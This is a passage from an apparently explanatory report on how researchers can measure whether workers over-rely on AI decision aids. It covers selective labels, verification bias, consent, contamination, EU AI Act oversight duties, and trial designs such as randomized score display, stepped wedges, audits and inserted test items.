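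Researchers can avoid the shortage of errors by planting them or by choosing cases the AI gets wrong, as they did with the Accenture staff and the Japanese physicians. But a physician who sees a bad list in every other case may become more watchful than one who sees one a month, so the catch rate may not carry over to ordinary work.

### Missing answers

Researchers can't count wrong outputs until someone determines which ones were wrong. Experts can review the cases, but two groups of 7,700 would total 15,400 cases, nearly three times the 5,666 visits that physicians rated in the first Nairobi study. Waiting for the outcome costs less but takes time. The Douglas County score predicts whether a child will leave home within two years, so a trial there wouldn't have complete results until two years after its last case.

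Some outcomes cannot be observed because of the decision itself. A defendant jailed before trial cannot miss a court date, so nobody can check a prediction that he would miss it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this the problem of selective labels, a term it credits to a 2017 study of bail decisions by Lakkaraju and colleagues. The problem also arises in child protection. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that researchers see whether a child goes into foster care only if the agency decided to investigate.

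Selective labels can make it impossible to measure appropriate reliance. Suppose an algorithm predicts that 200 defendants will miss their court dates. A judge jails 150 of them and releases 50, of whom 40 turn up. The algorithm was wrong about those 40, but nobody knows how many of the 150 in jail would also have turned up. The table shows four possibilities.

| Jailed defendants who would have turned up | Wrong predictions accepted (over-reliance) | Right predictions accepted | Discrimination |
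|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 94% | 94 points |
| 60 | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| 120 | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 150 | 79% | 0% | −79 points |

The court's records are consistent with every row, from a judge who is very good at spotting the algorithm's mistakes to one who does worse than chance.

To narrow the range, researchers often assume that defendants with the same records would have behaved alike on average, whether the judge jailed or released them. If all 200 defendants had identical records, then 80% of those jailed, or 120 people, would have turned up, just as 80% of those released did. The judge's discrimination would then be zero. But the assumption guarantees this result, because it rules out the possibility that the judge noticed something the records lack, such as a relative's promise to drive the defendant to court. The study was supposed to find out whether the judge had noticed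 anything like that.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about comparing algorithms with human decisions. When the decision maker sees information that the records lack, the data yield only a range of answers. To get a single answer, researchers must assume that, among people with the same records, the missing outcomes are missing at random and everyone had some chance of either decision.

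Checking whether a proposed solution works is also hard, because the real outcomes are still missing. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) therefore tested its method in simulations, where the researchers knew how every case would have turned out.

The evidence from Allegheny County supports many of the staff's decisions to investigate, but there is no comparable evidence about the families they turned away, so the data cannot show how many serious cases they missed.

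### Workers who never find out

Workers also see the results of only some decisions. This can prevent them from ever learning whether a machine is better than they are, as de Véricourt and Gurkan argued in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023).

In a mathematical model by De Véricourt and Gurkan, a decision maker supervises a machine through a long series of tasks, such as deciding which patients need a biopsy. Because the stakes are high, she focuses on the best choice for each patient and does not order biopsies just to test the machine. She learns whether the machine was right, and adjusts her opinion of it, only when she orders a biopsy. They call this verification bias.

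Suppose a machine recommends biopsies for 100 patients. The doctor agrees in 60 cases, and the biopsies find cancer in 45 of them. She decides against a biopsy for the other 40. If 30 of those 40 have cancer, the machine was right about 75 of the 100 patients and most of her overrides were mistakes. If only four have cancer, it was right about 49 and most of her overrides were sensible. In both cases she sees 45 cancers in 60 biopsies, so she can't tell from these results how accurate the machine is or whether she was right to override it.

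*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* identifies conditions under which a decision maker never decides whether the machine is better than she is. However many cases she handles, she regularly overrules it but never ignores it completely. She may also come to believe that the machine is better when it is not.

If this happens in practice, people who keep overriding a good system may be judging it sensibly from one-sided evidence, not acting on a dislike of algorithms. Experienced users could also have poorly calibrated trust, even after seeing thousands of cases.

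The model shows that such failures can happen, but not how common they are. Real doctors sometimes find out later whether they were right, when a patient they sent home comes back with symptoms. The argument is more worrying for decisions whose outcome the decision-maker never sees, such as rejecting a job applicant who then does well elsewhere.

In *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), a press release from the researchers' business school, ESMT Berlin, Gurkan says people need to learn from machines constantly and "not just selectively". One way to do this would be to check some cases that the worker would otherwise leave alone. Checking a fraud alert might take someone an hour, but doing a biopsy means putting a patient through an invasive procedure that the doctor thinks is unnecessary.

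### Harm and consent

The most direct way to measure over-reliance would be to give workers wrong advice on purpose and count how often they follow it. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a randomized field trial of faulty risk scores like Allegheny County's would not be ethically feasible. If researchers planted the 385 wrong outputs per group from the sample size calculation, and staff caught 40% in one group and 50% in the other, more than 420 would get through, and each could leave a child in danger or cause a family to be investigated for no reason.

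In child-welfare studies, staff can agree to take part, but the families who would bear most of the harm have not agreed. Asking them is rarely practical because an agency can't let a parent suspected of abuse choose how it assesses the report, and families who refused would probably differ from those who accepted.

Withholding a tool from some people is easier to justify when nobody yet knows whether it helps, a state of uncertainty that medical researchers call equipoise. The Colorado trial could leave half of households without scores on this basis, but the argument weakens as evidence for a tool builds up. An agency that already believes its tool protects children will be reluctant to switch it off for a comparison group.

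Researchers also have a problem when the AI makes a mistake they did not introduce. If they discover during a trial that a patient has received dangerous advice, they have to step in, and the outcome no longer shows what would have happened if the clinician had relied on the advice. If they review the notes only after the trial ends, they don't affect the outcome, but they also can't prevent the harm.

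Asking workers for consent can change the result, because people who know that a study concerns wrong outputs will look for them. Zalando avoided this by keeping its first experiment secret from category managers. Only discounts on clothes were at stake, though, and hiding changes to patients' treatment from their doctors would be much harder to defend.

### Colleagues, observers and updates

Once a trial starts, the difference between the groups tends to shrink. Workers in the comparison group may pick up what colleagues have learned from using the tool, which researchers call contamination. In Nairobi, clinicians with and without the tool worked in the same clinics, so they could easily have exchanged advice. But the rate of unresolved red alerts did not fall among those without it, which suggests that they learned little from the colleagues who had it.

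Contamination can also happen within one person's work. In Douglas County, the tool had no scores for some reports that arrived after 5 pm. Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers speculated about what the missing scores would have been. Caseworkers also made a game of guessing scores before opening them, and expected high numbers for families with long histories. Someone who has learned to predict scores can use those predictions in cases where no score is shown. If researchers randomly assign which cases show a score, that person will treat cases with and without scores more alike than someone who has never used the tool would.

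Assigning whole offices to one condition limits contamination but requires a larger trial. If each office handles 1,000 cases, the AI is wrong in 50 of them, and the correlation within offices is 0.05, each group needs about 26,600 cases from 27 offices. The European employment trial had three job centres in each group.

Workers who ignore a new feature also make its measured effect smaller. Alibaba's customer service agents used their assistant in only about a fifth of chats. METR had the opposite problem with developers who refused to work without AI, so it considered other study designs. The table shows how such problems would change the trial of the warning, assuming the AI errs in 5% of cases and without correcting for clustering.

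| Situation | Catch rates compared | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| The trial goes as planned | 40% and 50% | 7,700 |
| A quarter of the comparison group learns as much as the warning teaches | 42.5% and 50% | 13,800 |
| Half of the workers with the warning ignore it | 40% and 45% | 30,600 |
| After 3,850 cases, an update halves the AI's error rate | 40% and 50% | 11,550 |

The last row holds only if workers respond to the new version as they did to the old one. They may not, because people who have learned where a system tends to fail may keep checking for faults that the developer has fixed and overlook new ones. In that case, a trial that combines both versions gives an average that describes neither. Researchers could ask the developer to freeze the software, but staff and the public would go without improvements, and the results might describe a system that nobody uses any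 more.

The Douglas County tool and the work around it changed after Eiermann and colleagues collected their data. Meetings moved online during the pandemic, and between 2020 and 2025 the share of reports the county investigated fell by 8–10%, as the agency tried to correct the over-reporting of families of colour. Eiermann and colleagues therefore warn that their findings may not apply to other versions of the tool.

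Old versions of a system can also be impossible to recover. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not work out what the faulty Allegheny software would have displayed for reports that came in before its launch. So they had to compare decisions before and after the launch using the correct scores, which staff had not always seen.

Being studied may also change how people treat the AI. "This is why they're watching us," one Douglas County caseworker told a colleague during a recorded meeting. Eiermann and colleagues doubt that observation made much difference, because caseworkers did not know the research questions and chatted freely about their personal interests. The small talk suggests that they were at ease, but they knew the county wanted them to consider the score and may have discussed it more dutifully on camera. In a randomized trial, observation does less damage if it affects both groups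 equally. It can still distort the comparison if people rely on AI less when someone is counting how often they do so, as Almog's freelancers did.

### Getting access

Most of the evidence belongs to organisations that have little reason to share it. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that organisations are rarely open about technical faults like Allegheny County's, although such faults are not uncommon. A company that finds its staff accepting half of an AI system's mistakes could face lawsuits or lose customers if the figure became public.

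When an organisation does agree, it usually sets conditions. Eiermann and colleagues could not share their transcripts, which contain highly sensitive details about families, and must destroy them when their agreement with the county ends. They published their code and their method for classifying what caseworkers said, but other researchers cannot check those classifications against the conversations. Such checks can catch mistakes like the software error in Grimon and Mills's earlier results on equality.

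Selective publication can make an intervention look better than it is. Suppose 40 companies each test a warning that does nothing. At the usual significance level, about one will find a significant improvement by chance. If only that company publishes, the public record will contain one successful trial and no failed ones. Nobody knows how often this happens with workplace AI, because unpublished trials leave no public record unless researchers register them in advance. The many positive results in the healthcare review described earlier could reflect good tools, selective publication or both.

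The people who understand a system best often helped to build it or have a stake in its success. OpenAI's role in the first Nairobi study is an example. The reviewers did not know which clinicians had the tool, which limited how far a funder's hopes could influence their ratings, but this does not prevent a funder from influencing which outcomes the researchers measure. By contrast, none of the researchers who analysed the Douglas County meetings had helped to develop the tool.

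Given these obstacles, many researchers recruit crowd workers instead. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 such studies of decisions made with AI. They warn that money may motivate participants more than the imagined stakes of the decision, and that researchers often don't explain their choice of payment. One study they quote paid everyone a flat $2.50, so a participant would earn the same for accepting a wrong answer as for spending ten minutes finding the mistake.

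In Europe, a company may also need the support of its employees' representatives. German works councils, elected by staff, have a say over any technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, including a log of each worker's overrides. Reporting only team averages would protect individuals, but to correct for clustering, researchers need to know which decisions came from the same person. They can replace names with codes, but colleagues in a small office may still guess who is who, and data protection law generally still applies if someone can link the codes back to people.

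### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

Lawmakers have made human oversight a legal safeguard without much evidence that it works. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. Green argues that requiring oversight can make matters worse by giving agencies false confidence in a flawed algorithm and shifting the blame for its errors to front-line staff. He proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. This would create demand for field studies, but an agency can observe its staff using a tool in real work only after introducing it somewhere, so it would need a limited trial first.

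The European Union's AI Act includes oversight duties for "high-risk" systems, but they do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and access to public benefits. It also postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

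The delay is partly due to late technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then, they had published only one of the standards, which covers developers' quality management.

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee a particular level.

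The European Commission's *Article 26* will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers will have to tell affected workers and their representatives before introducing such a system, and organisations will have to inform people when a listed system helps to make decisions about them. None of these duties requires an organisation to measure how often its staff catch errors.

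Organisations must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. This could give researchers records that many organisations now discard. But some outcomes take longer than six months to learn, such as whether a jobseeker stayed unemployed for a year or a child went into care within two years. An organisation that kept its logs for only six months could delete the AI's output before anyone knew whether it was right.

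Article 60 of the EU AI Act sets separate rules for developers who test high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them or putting them into service. The developer needs an approved plan. The test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs (RGPD, *Article 60*). The 2026 amendment extended these rules to some products covered by Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 60*).

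Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, with an exception for some law enforcement tests. According to *Article 61*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition of the consent rules, the developer must first explain the test's nature and objectives. This protects participants but makes it hard to observe how they respond to unexpected errors. The rules do not cover an employer that compares two displays of a tool already in use, though data protection law and any required ethical review still apply.

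## Designs that randomize what workers see

A court cannot jail people at random to test an algorithm's predictions about them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the stakes in such settings often rule out randomizing the final decision. Researchers can still randomize what information an official sees and let the official decide as usual.

### Case by case in a Wisconsin court

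In May 2018 Brian Asmus, a court commissioner in Dane County, Wisconsin, was deciding whether a man facing several misdemeanour charges should pay bail. The man had missed a court date before, but a risk assessment recommended releasing him without payment. According to Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail*, Asmus called it a "close call" and followed the recommendation. A trial under way in the county at the time could estimate how much the assessment affected decisions on average, though not what Asmus would have done without it in this case.

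*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation. The judge can release the person on a signature bond (a written promise to return) or require cash bail, which the person must deposit to get out.

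Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in order and nobody else knew which came next, so prosecutors could not steer cases into either group. The trial ran for two and a half years, according to a county memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. Imai and colleagues analysed data on 1,891 people arrested in the first year.

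Randomizing cases is efficient because the same judge decides with and without the tool's printout, so strict judges cannot end up concentrated in one group. Researchers also know what the tool would have recommended in the cases where the judge did not see the printout. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used this to separate how often judges agreed with the tool from how much the tool influenced them. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the printout and 69.9% without it. A court that looked only at cases with the printout would report 75.5% adherence, but the printout accounted for only 5.6 percentage points of that.

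The judge required cash bail about equally often in both groups, as these counts from Imai and colleagues show:

| | Without the score (943 people) | With the score (948 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, missed a court date | 218 (23.1%) | 221 (23.3%) |
| Signature bond, appeared | 487 (51.6%) | 484 (51.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

To find out whether the decisions improved, researchers have to deal with selective labels. Suppose it is a mistake to give a signature bond to someone who then misses court, or to require cash bail from someone who would have appeared without it. The records do not show how many people on cash bail would have appeared anyway. But because the groups were effectively random, the share of people who would appear on a signature bond should be the same in both. If fewer of them received signature bonds in one group, more of them must have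 faced cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues use this to show that

change in mistakes = change in (signature bond, missed court) − change in (signature bond, appeared).

The counts above give 0.2 − (−0.6), so mistakes were about 0.8 percentage points more common with the score, with a margin of error of about seven points in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for people's records. They also found no significant change in mistakes about missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The judge agreed with the tool more often but did not become clearly better at choosing when to override it.

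This method shows how much the judge's error rate changed but not how high it was. It also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have missed court on a signature bond, even if bail would not have made them appear.

Imai and colleagues address that last problem by considering whether each person would appear in court after a lenient decision and after a strict one. "Safe" people would appear either way, "risky" people would miss court either way, and "preventable" cases would miss court only after a lenient decision. A helpful score should make the judge stricter in preventable cases and more lenient in safe ones. The researchers estimated that 67% of people were safe, 20% were risky and 13% were preventable, so in most cases the bail decision would not have changed whether the person appeared. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions in any of these groups.

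Nobody can observe how the same person would behave under both a strict and a lenient decision, so this analysis needs stronger assumptions. One is that strictness never makes misconduct more likely, which could be false if paying bail pushes someone into financial trouble. Another is that, among people with the same records, the judge's decision is unrelated to how they would behave. But the judge also read a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family. The estimates changed little when the researchers allowed for modest amounts of information missing from the records.

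All the decisions also seem to have come from one judge. Imai and colleagues write that "the judge" decided the 1,891 cases on 274 dates, although they sometimes refer to judges in the plural. If there was only one, the trial provides little evidence about how other judges would respond, and adding more of that judge's cases would not help. Fribourg's trial also randomized cases within each caseworker's load, but it had 86 caseworkers.

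These are interim results. Griffin, Danser and colleagues summarized the final report for the county in January 2024, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

### Two equally good scores

Comparing officials who see a score with officials who don't shows the effect of access to the tool. Measuring the effect of the score's value requires showing officials a better or worse score for the same person, and deliberately giving someone a worse score is hard to justify. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) found a way to vary the score at a selective American university.

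The university had made standardized tests optional during the pandemic, and its admissions officers had more applications to read with less information about each. The university gave officers a score from 1 to 10 that ranked applicants by their predicted chance of admission. They could use it to decide which applications to read first or to give a second look, but no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone.

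The researchers trained two models on the same kinds of information, one using applicants from 2020–21 and the other using applicants from both 2019–20 and 2020–21. The models were similarly accurate, with AUCs of 0.869 and 0.878 in one test and 0.809 and 0.820 in another. Yet they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment, and the average gap across all applicants was about one and a half points. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show officers, who did not know which model it came from.

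Lee and colleagues define algorithmic sensitivity as the average change in the decision when officials see the more favourable score instead of the less favourable one for the same person:

algorithmic sensitivity = average of (decision with higher score − decision with lower score),

where admission counts as 1 and rejection as 0. If officers admitted 40% of applicants when they saw the higher score and 30% when they saw the lower one, sensitivity would be 10 percentage points.

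Each applicant had only one displayed score, so the researchers compared groups. They separated applicants whom Model 1 rated higher from those whom Model 2 rated higher. Within each group, they calculated the difference in admission rates between applicants whose more favourable score was displayed and those whose less favourable score was displayed. They then averaged the two differences.

| Applicants | Number | Admitted, higher score shown | Admitted, lower score shown | Difference |
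|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 rated them higher | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | +0.29 points (p = 0.55) |
| Model 2 rated them higher | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | +0.56 points (p = 0.23) |
| All with different scores | 14,305 | – | – | +0.42 points (p = 0.21) |

The overall effect could easily be due to chance, and the margin of error rules out an increase in the admission rate of much more than one percentage point. But officers admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so a one-point increase, which the experiment can't rule out, would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

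Lee and colleagues also looked at 3,561 applicants who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model, because more of them had a realistic chance of admission. The average difference was only about half a percentage point, though with a wider margin of error. The effect did not grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened. Going by the published admission rates, the higher score raised admissions by about 2.4 percentage points when the models differed by three, and lowered them by about 4.3 percentage points when they differed by five. The paper gives some of these differences the wrong sign, but its conclusion that there is no consistent pattern still holds.

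The ethical case for the design is that the university could reasonably have used either model for everyone. The second model did slightly better in tests, but its older training data might have made it less suitable for new applicants, so the researchers did not knowingly give anyone an inferior score. A review board approved the study, and people still read every application. But the second model rated first-generation applicants and those from under-represented minorities about half a point higher on average than the first did. The researchers found no significant effect on admissions in either group, but they acknowledge that the design had a real consequence for applicants who received the lower of their two scores.

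Low sensitivity is reassuring if the concern is that an arbitrary choice of model might decide who gets a place, but it does not show that officers' trust was well calibrated. They may have ignored the score, or they may have taken it seriously while treating small differences as noise, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Admission rates rose steeply with the displayed score, but this would happen even if nobody looked at it, because the models predict admission from many of the same facts that officers consider.

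Calibrated officers would usually be somewhat sensitive to the score. As with the predictions in Fribourg, how much a score should influence them depends on how much it adds to what they already know. Showing no sensitivity would be appropriate if the score were useless, but a sign of under-reliance if it were very informative. College admissions have no agreed correct answer, so researchers can measure how strongly officers respond to a score but not whether that response is right.

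### Whole offices and staggered starts

When colleagues discuss cases, researchers can limit contamination by randomly choosing which offices, wards or teams receive the tool. They measure its effect on the whole group, including anything people learn from one another. If the study has only a few offices, one unusual manager can distort the result.

A staggered rollout, or stepped-wedge trial, assigns every office a random starting date. All the offices begin without the tool, and more of them switch to it at each step until they all have it. Agencies often introduce software gradually, so they may accept this design more easily than one that withholds the tool from some offices for the whole trial.

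When offices start using a tool at different times, later months have more offices with the tool, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the tool. Suppose four offices adopt a useless tool, one at the start of each quarter, while new staff training reduces the error rate in every office from 20% in the first quarter to 18%, 16% and 14% in the next three. The error rate will average 16% in the quarters when offices have the tool and 18.7% in the quarters when they don't. Comparing offices within the same quarter removes this false benefit, but in the last quarter every office has the tool, so no comparison is possible.

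These designs are rare. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 11 of the trials randomized groups of decision-makers, and only two of those used a stepped wedge. About three-quarters of the trials took place in laboratories or used invented cases.

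### Randomizing an invitation

Some workers refuse to give up a tool, as METR found with its software developers, and others never open it. An encouragement design lets workers choose whether to use the tool. Researchers randomly select some of them to receive an invitation, a short course or a reminder, then compare everyone selected with everyone not selected, whether or not they used the tool.

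As in Alibaba's customer service trial, the effect of using the tool is the change in the outcome divided by the change in use. If an invitation raises use from 30% to 50% of workers and lowers the error rate from 10% to 9%, the estimated effect of use is −1 ÷ 0.2 = −5 percentage points. This estimate applies only to workers who used the tool because of the invitation. Those who would have used it anyway may benefit more or less.

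As at Alibaba, the estimate also assumes that the invitation has no effect on people who never use the tool, so a course that reminds everyone to double-check their work would distort it. Weak invitations also require larger samples. If an invitation changes use by 20 percentage points, the study needs about 25 times as many people as a trial in which everyone in one group uses the tool and nobody in the other does. The design doesn't work once everyone already uses the tool.

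Wang and Baiocchi apply similar reasoning to individual decisions. They treat the display of advice as the encouragement and look at "yielding" decisions, in which a person would have departed from the recommendation unaided but follows it after seeing it. If nobody rejects a recommendation just because they have seen it, then

effect per yielding decision = change in share of correct decisions ÷ change in share that match the AI.

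Randomizing what workers see could help show whether their trust is calibrated. Suppose decisions are yes or no, and the AI is right in a share p of the cases where workers would have disagreed with it. If workers defer to the AI regardless of whether it is right, each changed decision adds 2p − 1 correct decisions on average. If p is 75%, that is 50 more correct decisions for every 100 changed. A gain well above 50 would suggest that workers defer mainly when the AI is right.

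The method divides the change in mistakes by the change in agreement, so its estimate is imprecise unless agreement changes a lot. In the pretrial experiment, mistakes rose by 0.8 percentage points and agreement rose by 5.6, which gives about 14 extra mistakes per 100 changed decisions. But the margin of error is more than 100 in either direction, so the results are too imprecise to tell whether the judge yielded in the right cases.

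### When earlier advice changes later decisions

All these comparisons become harder to interpret if using a tool changes how people work. Douglas County's caseworkers, for example, guessed at scores they could not see. A doctor who has seen an AI system's advice on 50 patients may have learned from it, come to depend on it or stopped reading it. In a trial that randomizes patients, that doctor's next decision without advice would still count as an ordinary unaided one.

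Wang and Baiocchi propose four effects that separate these possibilities. Suppose researchers could see how accurately the same doctors would handle their hundredth case under four different histories:

| Earlier cases | Hundredth case | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | No advice | 70% |
| No advice | Advice | 78% |
| Advice | Advice | 74% |
| Advice | No advice | 66% |

- The global effect compares constant advice with none at all: 74 − 70 = +4 points.
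- The immediate effect is what happens when people see advice for the first time: 78 − 70 = +8 points.
- The habituation effect is the difference that earlier advice makes to decisions with advice: 74 − 78 = −4 points.
- The skilling effect is the difference that earlier advice makes to decisions without it: 66 − 70 = −4 points.

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect. Here the tool helps less as doctors get used to it, and if they lose it, they do worse than before they had it. Someone who knew only the global effect would see a small benefit and miss both problems. Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training for a decline like this. They also suggest interviews, since people may have started either to follow the tool every time or to ignore it every time.

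Suppose a trial shows the same doctors advice for a random half of their patients. If half as much exposure causes half as much change, the doctors will be right in 76% of cases with advice and 68% without it. The measured benefit will be eight percentage points, although giving advice for every patient would produce a benefit of only four.

The error can also go the other way. Wang and Baiocchi give three mathematical examples in which earlier exposure changes how people use advice but not how they decide without it. In one, people gradually learn to accept right advice and reject wrong advice. If this learning would eventually raise accuracy by 10 points under constant exposure, a long trial that shows advice in half the cases would miss about 5 of those points. A case-by-case trial could therefore underestimate how much calibration improves with practice. In another example, people lose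 patience with a generally accurate system after seeing its mistakes, and the trial overestimates how well the tool would perform in constant use.

Only 51 of the 274 trials in the review examined whether effects changed with exposure or persisted after the advice stopped. Imai and colleagues tested whether the judge decided differently after a court day with more printouts, and found no sign of it (p = 0.71). But their simulations showed that the test would reliably detect only an influence large enough to nearly triple the odds of a harsher decision.

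Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" to measure all four effects. Researchers randomly assign some workers to have advice throughout and others never to have it. The rest either start without advice and gain it at a random time, or start with it and lose it at a random time. At any point, researchers can measure the immediate effect by comparing workers who have just gained advice with those who have never had it, and the skilling effect by comparing workers who have just lost advice with that same group. This would be a more direct test of whether doctors lose skill than the Polish colonoscopy study was, because chance would decide when each doctor had to work without AI.

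The design needs many workers, because only some of them contribute to each comparison. In one set of simulations, people became more inclined to follow advice as they saw more of it. To estimate the global effect more accurately than randomizing cases did, the double wedge needed more than about 830 decision-makers when this change was moderate and about 175 when it was strong. The median trial in the review had 89. A smaller trial that needs only the global effect may do better by giving each worker either constant advice or none.

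The double wedge also assumes that the software stays the same and that workers do not influence one another. If workers do influence one another, researchers may have to randomize whole sites, which makes the trial even larger. The design also requires some people to work without the tool for the entire trial, which METR's developers would probably have refused to do.

### Choosing a design

| Design | Obstacle it addresses | Main weakness |
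|---|---|---|
| Show the score in random cases | Officials must make the final decision, and some outcomes are never visible | Earlier advice can affect cases without a score |
| Show one of two equally good scores | Giving people a deliberately worse score would be unethical | Measures how much people respond, not whether they should |
| Give the tool to random offices | Colleagues learn from one another | Needs many offices |
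| Start offices at random times | An agency wants every office to have the tool eventually | Other changes over time can look like effects |
| Send random invitations | People refuse to use the tool or to give it up | Needs an invitation that changes use a lot |
| Start and stop advice at random times | Behaviour changes with experience | Needs many workers, some of whom never get advice |

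## Designs that establish whether reliance was right

Randomizing what workers see can show that an AI system's advice changed their decisions. To find out whether the changes were improvements, researchers also need to know when the AI was wrong and, ideally, what each worker would have decided alone.

### Recording the worker's answer first

When researchers ask for a worker's answer before showing the AI's advice, they can see whether the advice influenced each decision, but workers may then defend their first answers.

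*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each checked 40 dog X-rays from past cases for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight had to record provisional answers first, and they changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's.

The table covers the findings where the researchers expected experts to disagree least, so the ground truth is most reliable for these findings. Each answer was yes or no, so the radiologists' published accuracy determines the acceptance rates.

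| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted | 38% | 34% |
| Discrimination | 58 points | 60 points |

Recording an answer first seems to have made radiologists slightly less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They did not become clearly better at telling when it was right. They also found the AI less useful, though they spent no longer on each image (about 190 seconds on average in both groups).

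A study that collects first answers in every case therefore measures a way of working that the organisation may not normally use. Researchers could instead ask for first answers in a small random sample of cases. Comparing final decisions in those cases with final decisions in the rest would show how much asking for a first answer changes them.

### Auditing a sample of decisions

An organisation that reviews only overrides will never discover over-reliance, because it doesn't check the cases where staff accepted the AI's errors. Auditors need a random sample of all decisions, and they should judge each case without seeing the AI's output or the worker's decision.

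Most of a simple random sample will be cases the AI got right. Auditors can find more errors by oversampling outputs that are likely to be wrong, such as those with low confidence scores, and then weighting each group by its true size:

over-reliance = sum of (weight × wrong outputs accepted) ÷ sum of (weight × wrong outputs),

where the weight is the number of cases in the group divided by the number audited. Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases in a month and audits 600:

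| | Doubtful outputs | Other outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Cases audited | 300 | 300 |
| Weight | 3.33 | 30 |
| Wrong outputs found | 90 | 6 |
| Wrong outputs that workers had accepted | 36 | 5 |

Without weights, over-reliance appears to be 43% (41 of 96). With weights, it is 56% (270 of 480), because the audit underrepresents errors that did not look doubtful, and workers accepted most of those.

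Oversampling helps less than the number of errors suggests. The 96 wrong outputs in this oversampled sample are only as informative as about 40 from a simple random sample, while a simple random sample of 600 would contain about 29. The estimate also depends heavily on the six errors in the second group, and would fall to 50% if workers had accepted four of them instead of five.

Later evidence can sometimes replace an auditor. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines AI that searches for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, in live clinical use. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, the radiologist and the AI agreed on 54% of follow-up scans that there was no clot. Some of those overrides were probably mistakes, but treatment may have cleared other clots, and patients who have a second scan may differ from those who don't.

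### Inserting test items into live work

Airports have long tested security staff while they work. Software called threat image projection adds images of guns, knives or bombs to the X-rays of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the software had added the item.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The screeners knew about the monitoring. After finding an artificial item, they had to examine the bag again with that item removed, in case there was also a real threat.

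Screeners who found more artificial items also did better in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security. The odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation in a screener's score on artificial items. But screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for artificial ones. The scores were better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would catch.

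It takes many tests to compare individuals. Reliability, in the statistical sense, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If a set of tests has reliability r, a set k times as long has reliability

k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r].

About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough comparison. By this formula, 200 would give 0.82 and 400 would give 0.90. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining.

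Average detection of artificial items rose over the four years until scores no longer distinguished well between good screeners. Screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images, some of which look unrealistic. Without a comparison group, the data cannot show whether the testing itself improved detection.

The X-ray machines in the study did not detect explosives automatically, so these tests measured screeners' own detection rather than their reliance on AI. To measure over-reliance, an organisation would insert cases with a known answer and a wrong AI recommendation. *Human review*, by the UK data protection regulator (ICO), lists a similar test as an optional check that human review is meaningful. In this test, called "mystery shopping", an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information.

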